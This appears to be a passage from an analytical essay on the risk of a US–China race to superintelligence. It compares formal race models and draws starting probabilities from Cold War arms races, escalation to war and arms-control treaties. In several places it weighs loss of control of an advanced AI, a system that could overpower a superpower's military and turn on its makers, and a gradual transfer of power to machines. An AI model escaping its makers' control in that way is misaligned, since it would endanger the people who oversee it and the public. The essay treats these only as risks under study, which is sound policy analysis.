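
chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.3, a decisiveness of 1 gives the leader a 57% chance of winning, and a decisiveness of 10 gives it 95%. If *m* is low, cutting corners buys little, so states stay careful. The danger usually grows as *m* rises, and when *m* is infinite the two-team formula above comes back.

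Luck also changes how information affects risk. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and ease off, or that they are level and drop their precautions. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that.

Their historical cases fit this pattern only loosely. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might well have calmed that contest, but the case concerns how many missiles the Americans built and offers little evidence about whether they built them less safely.

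The atomic bomb is a closer parallel. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results. By 1942, American and British officials were confident that they could build a bomb, and they put speed ahead of caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this change to rising decisiveness. But the United States was also at war with Germany by then, so rising enmity would explain the change just as well.

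For AI, they warned that unfounded hype about rapid progress, such as talk of imminent human-level AI, could make a race more dangerous. Experts at the time thought human-level AI was decades away, but Rendall and colleagues report that forecasts have since shortened a great deal, so the example is weaker now. If AI progress has become faster and more predictable, *m* has probably risen, and publishing exact comparisons between American and Chinese models is less clearly a good idea than it was. In this model, a comparison would still calm the race if it showed China far behind, but would intensify it if it showed the two countries level.

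Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If losers run dangerous tests too, each state benefits less from its own precautions, because a rival may cause the disaster anyway, so they all take fewer precautions. This case is more realistic for AI, because a system can do great harm before anyone wins the race.

### When a larger lead is more dangerous

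In the two-team formula, a larger lead always makes the leader safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that this is not always true once states have time to learn.

In the game, two states gradually gain knowledge of a technology. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy the technology without danger. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −*e* if its rival wins, and −1 if there is a disaster.

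A follower that is too far behind to have much chance of winning, or that could tolerate losing, waits and deploys only if it catches up. A gap between leader and follower is then safer than a tie. But a follower that dreads losing, and whose cruder technology has a decent chance of working, will take the risk and deploy immediately. The race would become safer if that follower caught up, because it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. The leader may also rush to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

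Under the conditions Stafford and colleagues set out, the result depends on enmity multiplied by the performance of the follower's cruder technology. When this product is very low, nobody takes any risk. When it is moderate, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, and when it is high, the reverse is true.

China's best released models are four to eight months behind. It therefore looks like a capable follower, so the effect of the American lead depends heavily on Chinese enmity. If China could tolerate coming second, a longer American lead would probably reduce the danger, but if it expected permanent subjection, the same lead could increase it. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help the follower catch up. Reducing enmity may be more effective, and it never raises the risk in their model.

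Making the technology safer can also raise the overall risk of disaster. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back their most powerful version if deploying it carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, both deploy it whenever they can. Safety research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start deploying that version. Further safety improvements would then reduce the risk. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be deploying their most powerful version already, so safety research is more likely to help.

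That complicates a proposal by Rendall and colleagues that countries share whatever they learn about alignment. They argue that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Those locks made existing weapons safer, but a partial solution to alignment might persuade a hesitant government to build a system it would not otherwise have built.

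Sharing can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution* by Stafford and Trager (2022), a leader gives a follower other technical knowledge in return for a promise not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the prize for coming first is large, this bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between them.

### Whether the reasons for racing defeat themselves

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should refuse to race. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. But they argue that a country would have to get past three dangers to win the race.

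A state racing to build superintelligence would have to avoid a war. If its rivals understand what superintelligence would do, they have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They might not attack if they didn't understand this, but that contradicts the second assumption. They might not find out about the project, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or they might expect to win the race themselves, but then the race is close and the state's own victory is far from certain.

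The winner would also have to keep control of its system, since a system that can overpower a superpower's armed forces is a threat to its makers if they lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise keep up, and that control is hardest to keep when growth is very fast. The last danger is that the officials who control such a system would have enough power to end democracy at home.

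They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The difference matters for estimating risk because a trust dilemma can have two stable outcomes, and small changes in what each government believes can shift it from one to the other.

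*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk from racing at 15% and allows the harm from a disaster to exceed the benefit of a victory. A simplified version keeps the 15% figure and values a safe victory at 1, a safe defeat at 0 and a disaster at −*C*. Two equally capable states can each race or pause, and a state that races always beats one that pauses.

If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 2.3, so a government that considers a disaster at least that bad has no reason to break a mutual pause. But if its rival is already racing, pausing is worth −0.15*C* and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Racing is then better however bad the disaster would be, because the rival has already created the danger.

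This changes if a second racer adds to the risk. If the risk is 15% when one government races and 25% when both do, a government does better by pausing alone once *C* is above 3.75. So two governments that agree about how bad a disaster would be can still disagree about racing, because one thinks that joining the race would add to the risk and the other thinks the risk is just as high when only its rival races.

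Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations in their fuller model. In the first, both states pause. In the second, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. The third is a trust dilemma, in which either of these outcomes can last. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears a disaster and expects to win anyway, but the follower takes this as its chance to overtake, so even a confident leader may not be able to slow down safely. Pausing becomes easier if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible.

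Katzke and Futerman argue convincingly that racing to superintelligence is much more dangerous than its advocates admit, but less convincingly that it is self-defeating. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so an advocate of racing can agree that it would be ruinous and still give it a 1% chance. The end of democracy would harm citizens, but may not deter the officials who would hold the power. A government that prefers mutual restraint still has to decide what to do if it believes its rival has already started. Katzke and Futerman rely on inspections to prevent that. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI, which looks doubtful now that commercial companies produce the leading general systems.

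### Three ways to lose a race

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) first model how supporters of racing see the situation, as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then change two of these payoffs.

They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because they think racers underestimate the danger. Solving alignment would deal with only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they list. The other four are a preventive war, misuse by whoever controls the AI, a series of shocks that society cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Laws and treaties against these take time to develop, and a race leaves less time for them. Much safety research also consists of tests that show when a developer should stop, which are of little use if competition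 keeps the developer from stopping.

Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that advanced AI could do much of the safety work itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, and competitors will want to put most of their AI labour into building the next generation.

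They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. A country might need to be 15 steps ahead of its rival instead of one, and the rival could steal the leader's model, sabotage its project or attack its data centres.

They write that, with these changes, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly true, but in their revised table a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers, and their case depends mainly on a separate claim, that racing makes the rival more likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to.

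They consider two alternatives. The first is deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. They expect this to work only for a while, because better algorithms will eventually make large data centres unnecessary, and a mistaken strike could escalate to nuclear war. The second, which they prefer, is cooperation backed by inspections and penalties for cheating, though they admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough.

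In their later paper with Rendall, they reduce the argument to three risks. A country that enters the race may lose it, may set off a war, or may win and then lose control of its AI. They note that the first two are familiar from past arms races. American advocates of racing usually cite the danger of losing as a reason to go faster, but it is also a reason not to start a race that the other side might win.

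The three risks cannot simply be added together, because defeat is not in itself an AI catastrophe, and a major war could halt AI development before anyone loses control of an AI system. If a race carries a 5% chance of such a war, and a 10% chance of losing control if there is no war, the combined risk is 5% plus 10% of the remaining 95%, or 14.5%. The race adds less than this, because some of the danger would exist without it.

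### The case for racing

The two-team formula gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 40% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 leaves none, because the leader can take every precaution and still win. Rendall and colleagues report that Aschenbrenner suggested using part of such a lead for extra alignment work while AI is improving itself, and the rest to negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

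How the leader gets its lead matters, though. If the measures that increase the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 also frighten the follower and raise its enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the danger rises from 40% to 50%. Export controls slow Chinese developers down, but they could also raise Beijing's enmity. Going faster helps only if the rival doesn't speed up by the same amount.

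A lead must also be large and secure enough to use for safety work. A country that is six months ahead can pause for six months at most without falling behind, and only if nobody steals its best model. Six months might help a lot if AI systems were doing most of the alignment research by then, but would help very little if the problem needed ten years of work by people.

A single company also cannot use a national lead to pause on its own, because an American rival would overtake it long before a Chinese one did. Washington would have to make all the leading companies stop together. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it wants to, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. They add that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on China doing nothing while the United States builds superintelligence, and then either accepting American terms or being defeated with acceptable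 losses.

The other argument for racing is that a rival's victory could itself be a catastrophe. The formal models are a poor guide to this argument because they exclude its most extreme version, in which a competitor would prefer disaster to a rival's victory (enmity above 1). Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out of their model, and Stafford and colleagues assume that enmity is below 1. Yet some people would rather risk extinction than live under a permanent tyranny. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

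Most advocates of racing need only a weaker claim, that a catastrophe is more likely if the rival wins. The rival might be more careless, or more willing to kill with its new power. Suppose an American victory carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a Chinese victory carries 20%, and each is equally likely. The total risk is 15%. If racing raises the chance of an American victory to 80%, the total falls to 12%, before counting the danger from haste. So racing reduces the risk if haste adds less than three percentage points, and increases it if haste adds more. In general, racing lowers the risk if

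gain in the chance of winning × difference in risk between the two winners > risk added by haste

This is the strongest argument for racing because it can hold even if a rival's victory isn't certain to be a disaster and the race itself adds risk. But one side's victory must be meaningfully more dangerous than the other's, and racing must have a real effect on who wins. If the two victories are equally dangerous, the left side of the inequality is zero and any haste is a net loss. A Chinese analyst who thinks an American victory would be more dangerous can use the same inequality to recommend that China race. If both governments follow such advice, their efforts may cancel out, leaving neither more likely to win and the world with the added risk.

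### Numbers that nobody has measured

None of the main quantities in these models has been measured, and some may not be measurable. A lead of 0.3 means that a follower would have to give up 0.3 of its safety to catch up. Nobody knows how much danger a month of testing removes, so the American lead can't be converted into this unit. Enmity has no agreed scale either. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and suggest judging it by how confident officials sound about progress.

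The 15% that Roussel and colleagues use comes from surveys in which between 38% and 51.4% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. These researchers gave informed opinions about the total danger from advanced AI, and many of them presumably expected companies and countries to compete. Their answers may therefore already include the risk from a race, and adding a premium for racing could count that risk twice.

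The models also assume much of what people use them to defend. Each has a prize that somebody wins, so it cannot be evidence that AI development has a finish line. Most treat a country as a single player with a single safety level, although the last section's evidence points to competition among companies. They also treat precautions as always slowing a team down, but some precautions will help a developer win if armies and customers refuse to buy unreliable systems. Competition could then make AI safer in those respects, but it would be unlikely to help with dangers that buyers cannot see.

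Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster, by analogy with evidence that democracies take greater care to limit casualties in war. In their model, races are therefore more dangerous when autocracies take part. Because this result follows directly from the assumption, citing it as evidence that China would be the more reckless developer would be circular.

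The direction of an effect is more trustworthy when it stays the same across different models. More enmity never makes the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues or Stafford and colleagues, although all three assume that enmity is the motive for neglecting safety. The effects of a larger lead and of better information depend on the other inputs, so neither can be taken as a general rule. The size of the danger is the least reliable output. With the lead fixed at 0.3, raising enmity from 0.3 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 70%, and the evidence about Washington and Beijing is too imprecise to place them within that range. An estimator can still use the models to check how much the risk added by a race changes when the rival is assumed to be less hostile or further behind.

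## Setting a starting probability from the historical record

The race models start from a rival that is already racing. Anyone who wants a probability that it is racing usually looks to history. The historical record can help with three different questions:

- How often was a feared rival really racing? The answer gives a prior for whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first, or whether Washington is, if the estimator is Chinese.
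- How often did arms races end in war? This matters for the danger of a war over AI.
- How often did states keep agreements to hold back? This matters for whether a coordinated slowdown would last.

An arms race that starts by mistake can still end in war, so the fact that Americans once raced against an imaginary Soviet lead does not show that arms races are nothing to worry about.

### Six programmes that Americans raced against or missed

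For this count, a case is a hit if the rival was seriously pursuing the goal Americans feared when they decided how to respond. It is a miss if the rival had only a small research project or started its programme years later.

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work, according to Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). He correctly assumed that German scientists knew what American ones knew. But that same month Werner Heisenberg, who led the German project, told a military delegation that he doubted that a bomb was feasible, and Germany abandoned the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express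 doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not accept this as final because nobody had ruled out a German bomb. Allied investigators who followed the troops into Europe found in November 1944 that there was no German bomb and were certain by the spring of 1945, so Compton's warning counts as a miss.

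The "bomber gap" began at a Soviet air display in 1955. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten Bison heavy bombers seem to have flown past the stands in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20 and inferred that up to 40 were in service. In July 1956, photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no Bisons at any of nine long-range bomber bases, but American analysts overestimated Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957. By 1958 their estimates were close to the truth. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and put its effort into missiles, so this also counts as a miss.

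Fear of a "missile gap" followed in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, blame the fear on Soviet secrecy and boasting, limited intelligence and biased analysis. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list what each agency had predicted a year earlier. In September 1961, the agencies sharply cut their joint estimate in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The last row of the table comes from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), an estimate published by the same office.

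| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | For 1961 | For 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later American count | 4 | 105–120 |

The new evidence came mainly from satellites. The first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Bird and Bird point out that analysts had to prove a negative, because a few empty sites did not rule out missiles elsewhere. In the spring of 1961, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, also reported that Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing.

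The joint estimate of September 1961 was too high for that year but nearly right about 1963. It correctly stated that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better model. It also estimated that the Soviet Union already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. The missile gap counts as a failed prediction because the Soviet Union was not rushing to deploy a large ICBM force in the late 1950s. But it was working hard on missiles, and anyone who concluded from the error that it was idle would have been badly surprised by 1963.

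President Truman ordered work on an American hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, after its advocates argued that the Soviet Union might be ahead. The Soviet programme was real, though the United States had no information about it until the first test in August 1953, according to Holloway in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. Wellerstein and Geist found in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017) that Soviet physicists had recorded the two main ideas behind the bomb tested in 1953 by 1949. That bomb was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and by November 1955 the Soviet Union had tested a far more efficient two-stage design.

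This case counts as a hit, but only narrowly. *Thermonuclear milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) reports that within four days of Truman's order a Soviet committee discussed how to speed up work on its own hydrogen bomb, and that the Council of Ministers commissioned the work on 26 February. Holloway concludes that Truman's decision and the American tests made the Soviet effort more urgent. *Research note*, an earlier article on declassified American documents, notes that Soviet writers do not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus, and suggests that pressures inside the Soviet Union mattered more. On either account, the Soviet research had begun before Truman acted.

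The race to the Moon is harder to code. President Kennedy set the goal of a landing in May 1961. The CIA had told his advisers that it did not know whether the Soviet Union was heading there, and Day and Siddiqi's *Moon in the Crosshairs* describes Apollo as a response to a perception rather than to a Soviet lunar programme. The Soviet Union did not commit to a crewed landing until 3 August 1964, as Siddiqi shows in *Soviet Decision to go to the Moon* (2004). Soviet managers had been alarmed that May by an American test flight that put an uncrewed Apollo spacecraft into orbit, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

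After the Americans landed on the Moon in 1969, the Soviet Union denied that it had ever competed. Many people in the 1970s believed the denial, and Reason's *The Moon Race Cover-Up* (1979) complained that the loser's version of history seemed to have prevailed. Soviet officials admitted to competing only in 1989, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The race did take place, but it had not begun in 1961, when Americans already feared it, so this case is a miss judged by what was true when Kennedy decided.

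The last case is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States gave up its own programme in 1969, and both countries signed the convention banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion at the time, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on weapons under civilian cover, and outsiders learned the full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* recounts. President Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged the programme in January 1992.

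This case counts as a hit, though Washington feared too little in 1972. Moscow made the opposite mistake, according to the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Soviet officials seem to have expanded anthrax production because they wrongly believed that the Americans were doing the same. That belief was apparently sincere, but *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to Congress, calls the public accusations of germ warfare that Moscow had made since 1949 fabrications.

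### How the choice of cases fixes the answer

With so few cases, the plain share of hits is a poor estimate. Three misses out of three would give a probability of zero, as if a feared rival could never be racing. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss:

starting probability = (hits + 1) / (cases + 2)

With no cases at all the rule gives 50%. As real cases accumulate, the two imaginary ones matter less.

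Suppose someone codes the Moon programme as a hit because the Soviet Union did eventually race. The starting probability is then 1/5, or 20%, using only the German bomb and the two "gaps"; 4/5, or 80%, using only the hydrogen bomb, the Moon and biological weapons; and 4/8, or 50%, using all six cases. Three people could each describe the history accurately, start from a different one of these figures, and disagree about China for years.

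The 80% and the 50% do not survive the dates, however. With the Moon programme correctly coded as a miss, the figures are:

| Reference class | Hits | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| German bomb, bomber gap, missile gap | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| All six | 2 of 6 | 37.5% |
| Hydrogen bomb, Moon programme, biological weapons | 2 of 3 | 60% |

The best single figure is 37.5%, because it uses every case. The 20% and 60% figures are useful for checking how much an estimate depends on the choice of figure. None of the three is precise. If the six cases were random draws from a large set of similar cases, and every underlying rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, there would be a 90% chance that the true rate lay between 13% and 66%. The cases are not independent, however, since the Soviet Union built few bombers partly because it had turned to missiles.

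The list also leaves out the first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, much earlier than the Americans had expected. Counting it as a hit raises the estimate from 37.5% to 44%. Biological weapons arguably don't belong in a class of feared programmes, since few Americans suspected anything on that scale in 1972. Removing them from the original six lowers the estimate to 29%.

Hits can also take longer to discover. Americans found out that they were wrong about Germany, Soviet bombers and Soviet missiles within about four years. A nuclear test revealed the Soviet hydrogen bomb almost as quickly. But the Soviet Moon programme stayed officially secret for 25 years after the decision to start it, and the biological weapons programme for almost 20. A list of recent cases would tend to contain too few hits, because some secret programmes would not yet have been discovered.

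*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns against mistaken sprints, which are rushes to build a weapon because of a rival effort that does not exist or is much smaller than people think. Its two examples are the German bomb and the missile gap. The article argues that two generations of American experts made this mistake and that key participants later regretted it. The sprints also did lasting damage. Soviet spies stole the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, so the Soviet Union got its own bomb sooner. ICBMs left an American president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

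The argument is a useful corrective to alarm, but two mistaken sprints cannot supply a base rate. The article says that some sprints were not mistaken, and that the scientists who pressed for a bomb in 1942 were right to do so given the little they knew. A low probability also does not settle what to do, since even a 20% chance that Hitler would get the bomb first would have persuaded most people to build one. The argument is stronger for the later period, when the project carried on as the German threat faded. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear that there was no race.

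A rival would read the same six cases quite differently. The United States rushed to build the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and intercontinental missiles, had a far larger bomber force than the Soviet Union, and went to the Moon. Biological weapons were the only case in which it had really stopped. A foreign analyst who asked how often Washington was racing would count five cases out of six and arrive at 75%. That is too high as a general rate, since Americans remember most of these episodes because their country raced. But a Chinese official who starts from a high probability that the Americans are racing is using the same method as an American who starts from a low one for China.

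### How often arms races end in war

The best-known estimate of how often arms races end in war, from Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), is also the least reliable. Wallace studied 99 disputes between major powers in which war was a real possibility, and identified arms races by fitting curves to each country's military spending. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with only three of the other 71.

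Other researchers soon challenged these numbers. Wallace had not published the measurements behind his index, and the index probably counted some build-ups in which only one side was arming. He had also split the world wars into pairs of countries, so a war between three countries and three others would count as nine cases, each of which would seem to confirm that arms races lead to war. When the political scientist Paul Diehl recoded the disputes in 1983, he found that war followed three of the 13 disputes with an arms race and nine of the 73 without one. That difference could easily be due to chance, and three quarters of the wars in his data had no arms race before them.

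Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle whether arms races are linked to war by testing different measures of arms races on different sets of disputes. The link was positive and significant in every combination, and it held when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. In one of her larger samples, war followed 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race and 17 of 204 without one.

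These studies include an arms race only if a dispute follows it. For example, six of ten arms races might frighten both sides into avoiding any confrontation, while the other four lead to one dispute each, one of which becomes a war. A researcher who counts disputes would report a war rate of 25%, although only 10% of the races ended in war. This selection effect leaves out the races that supporters of "peace through strength" would cite.

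Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison dealt with this in 2005 by listing arms races between long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed. They found that rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars, which counts against the idea that arms races usually deter conflict. A newer data set borrows their approach but still counts confrontations rather than arms races. It covers 2,324 confrontations between rivals and counts a war only where at least 1,000 people died.

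| Count | War after an arms race | War without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |
| Newer count of rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 |

In the counts other than Wallace's, which agree fairly well, war followed 20 to 25% of the disputes that came after an arms race, about two or three times the rate for other disputes.

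That doesn't mean arms races double or triple the risk, because states also arm when they already expect a war. Ethiopia and Eritrea, for example, arguably began building up their forces in about 1996 and went to war in 1998. The build-up may have helped cause the war, or the quarrel between them may have caused both. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious.

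Heavy spending on arms can help a forecaster predict war even if it doesn't cause it, since governments buy tanks mainly because they expect to need them. Companies build most AI data centres because they expect customers, so heavy spending on AI is a weaker sign of a coming war. An estimator who applies the historical rate to AI unchanged will probably overstate the risk.

The rate of roughly one in four also applies to a single dispute. If each dispute had a 26% chance of escalating and the chances were independent, a race with three serious disputes would carry a risk of war of about 60%. A race with none might carry almost no risk. So the estimator has to judge separately how many military confrontations, for example over Taiwan, an AI race would cause.

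The figure quoted most often in discussions of China is higher, and comes from the political scientist Graham Allison. He counted 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Laplace's rule then gives a 72% probability of war in the next such case. Each of Allison's cases covers a whole transition, which may last for decades, so his figure is consistent with a much lower rate of war per dispute.

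Its weakness is the list of cases. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that it is unclear what counts as a case. Britain was the leading power in the mid-nineteenth century and did not go to war to stop Prussia from creating a German empire, yet the list includes Britain and Germany only for a later period, which ended in the First World War. The list also counts Japan as a challenger to the United States in 1941, although Japan was nowhere near overtaking the American economy. Adding or removing cases like these could change the total by several.

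Nuclear weapons may have changed the odds too. Allison's list has two cases since 1945, the Cold War and the rise of Germany within Europe, and neither led to war. The rule gives a 25% chance of war for that class, but two of the four cases behind this figure are imaginary ones that the rule adds. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other, the Soviet Union and China on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, but both conflicts stayed limited. Most wars fall far short of the scale of an AI catastrophe, so a rate for wars of every size does not give the rate of AI catastrophes.

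### How often states have kept agreements to hold back

The closest precedents for a coordinated slowdown are treaties that limited what the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, could test or own. Six of the most important are the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, and the START treaties of 1991 and 2010.

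Moscow broke three of these arms control treaties. Its biological programme was by far the worst breach. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. NATO supported the charge, but Russia denied it.

No one has found a comparable American programme in breach of these treaties. The closest case is a small one. In 1975 investigators discovered that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison after President Nixon ordered its destruction. But the United States has repeatedly left agreements. It gave notice and withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. In 2018 it also abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Russia suspended its participation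 in the 2010 New START treaty in 2023.

A partner that leaves openly is less dangerous than one that cheats, because the other side knows it has left, but either can end a slowdown. If an agreement succeeds only when neither side seriously cheats, suspends or leaves, then only the test ban and the 1991 treaty succeeded, out of six. The rule then gives a 37.5% chance of success. (This matches the starting figure for a racing rival only by coincidence.) For secret cheating alone, the rule gives a 50% chance for Moscow and 12.5% for Washington.

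These figures depend on how long the agreement has to last. Four of the six held for at least ten years, which gives 62.5%. The INF Treaty eventually failed, but by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. If an AI slowdown is meant to give safety researchers five or ten more years, a treaty that would collapse after 20 years is good enough.

Moscow's cheating also varied with how likely it was to escape detection. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and Moscow kept its weapons programme secret for almost two decades. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and the tests that Washington complained about came years later. The Krasnoyarsk radar was too big to hide, and American satellites found it before it was finished. AI research resembles biology more than radar in that the same laboratories and staff can do both permitted and forbidden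 work, but a very large data centre is hard to conceal.

China has never joined a treaty that caps the size of its nuclear forces, so it has had no chance to keep or break one. With no cases to count, the rule gives 50%, which only reflects the lack of evidence. The rest of China's record is mixed. Like the United States, it signed the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests but never ratified it, and its last announced test was that year. In 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on China for sending missile technology to Pakistan after promising to respect international export limits.

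China's unilateral behaviour is better documented. No treaty obliged it to limit its arsenal, but it kept a small force for more than half a century after its first nuclear test in 1964, while the American stockpile reached over 31,000 warheads in 1967. China's policy then changed. The Pentagon estimated its stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 by 2024, and expected over 1,000 warheads by 2030. This build-up broke no agreement, and the United States still had about 3,700 warheads after decades of reductions.

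China stayed far behind in nuclear weapons for its first 55 years as a nuclear power, then began a rapid build-up. A forecaster who knew only the earlier period would have given that build-up a very low probability. Someone who looks only at the last few years may assume that China always races, which is wrong about most of its nuclear history. A state may hold back because it is poor, because its technology is crude or because it thinks a small force is enough, and any of these reasons can disappear. The older record supports a prior that China can tolerate being far behind in a decisive weapon for a long time, but the recent build-up suggests that it may not keep doing so.

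### Choosing a reference class for AI

An estimator can move most of the figures in this section by 20 points or more, without altering any historical fact, by changing the class of cases, the definition of a hit or the date at which each case is judged. The best protection is to write down all three before counting anything. The Moon programme shows why the date is needed. An estimator can also ask whether each case would still be on the list if it had turned out the other way. A class called "mistaken American arms races" fails that test because it excludes any race that turned out not to be a mistake.

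It also helps to use several reference classes and carry their full range, here 20% to 60%, into the rest of the estimate, because a single number would hide most of the uncertainty.

Races that never began are the easiest cases to forget because little is written about them. Sweden worked towards an atomic bomb and gave it up in the 1960s. Argentina and Brazil, which both had secret nuclear programmes, agreed in 1991 to let each other inspect their plants. China kept its arsenal small. An estimate of how often states that could have raced did so should include these three cases. Adding them to the original six as cases without a race lowers the estimate from 37.5% to 27%. Forgotten cases in which states did race should be added too, because otherwise the estimate would be biased downwards.

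AI differs from every case in any reference class an estimator might choose. Companies run the leading AI projects, whereas governments ran all six of the feared programmes. A historical rate of state sprints therefore doesn't show whether companies will hurry even without a state sprint. Estimators should use that rate for the probability of a state-directed sprint and judge competition between companies from current evidence.

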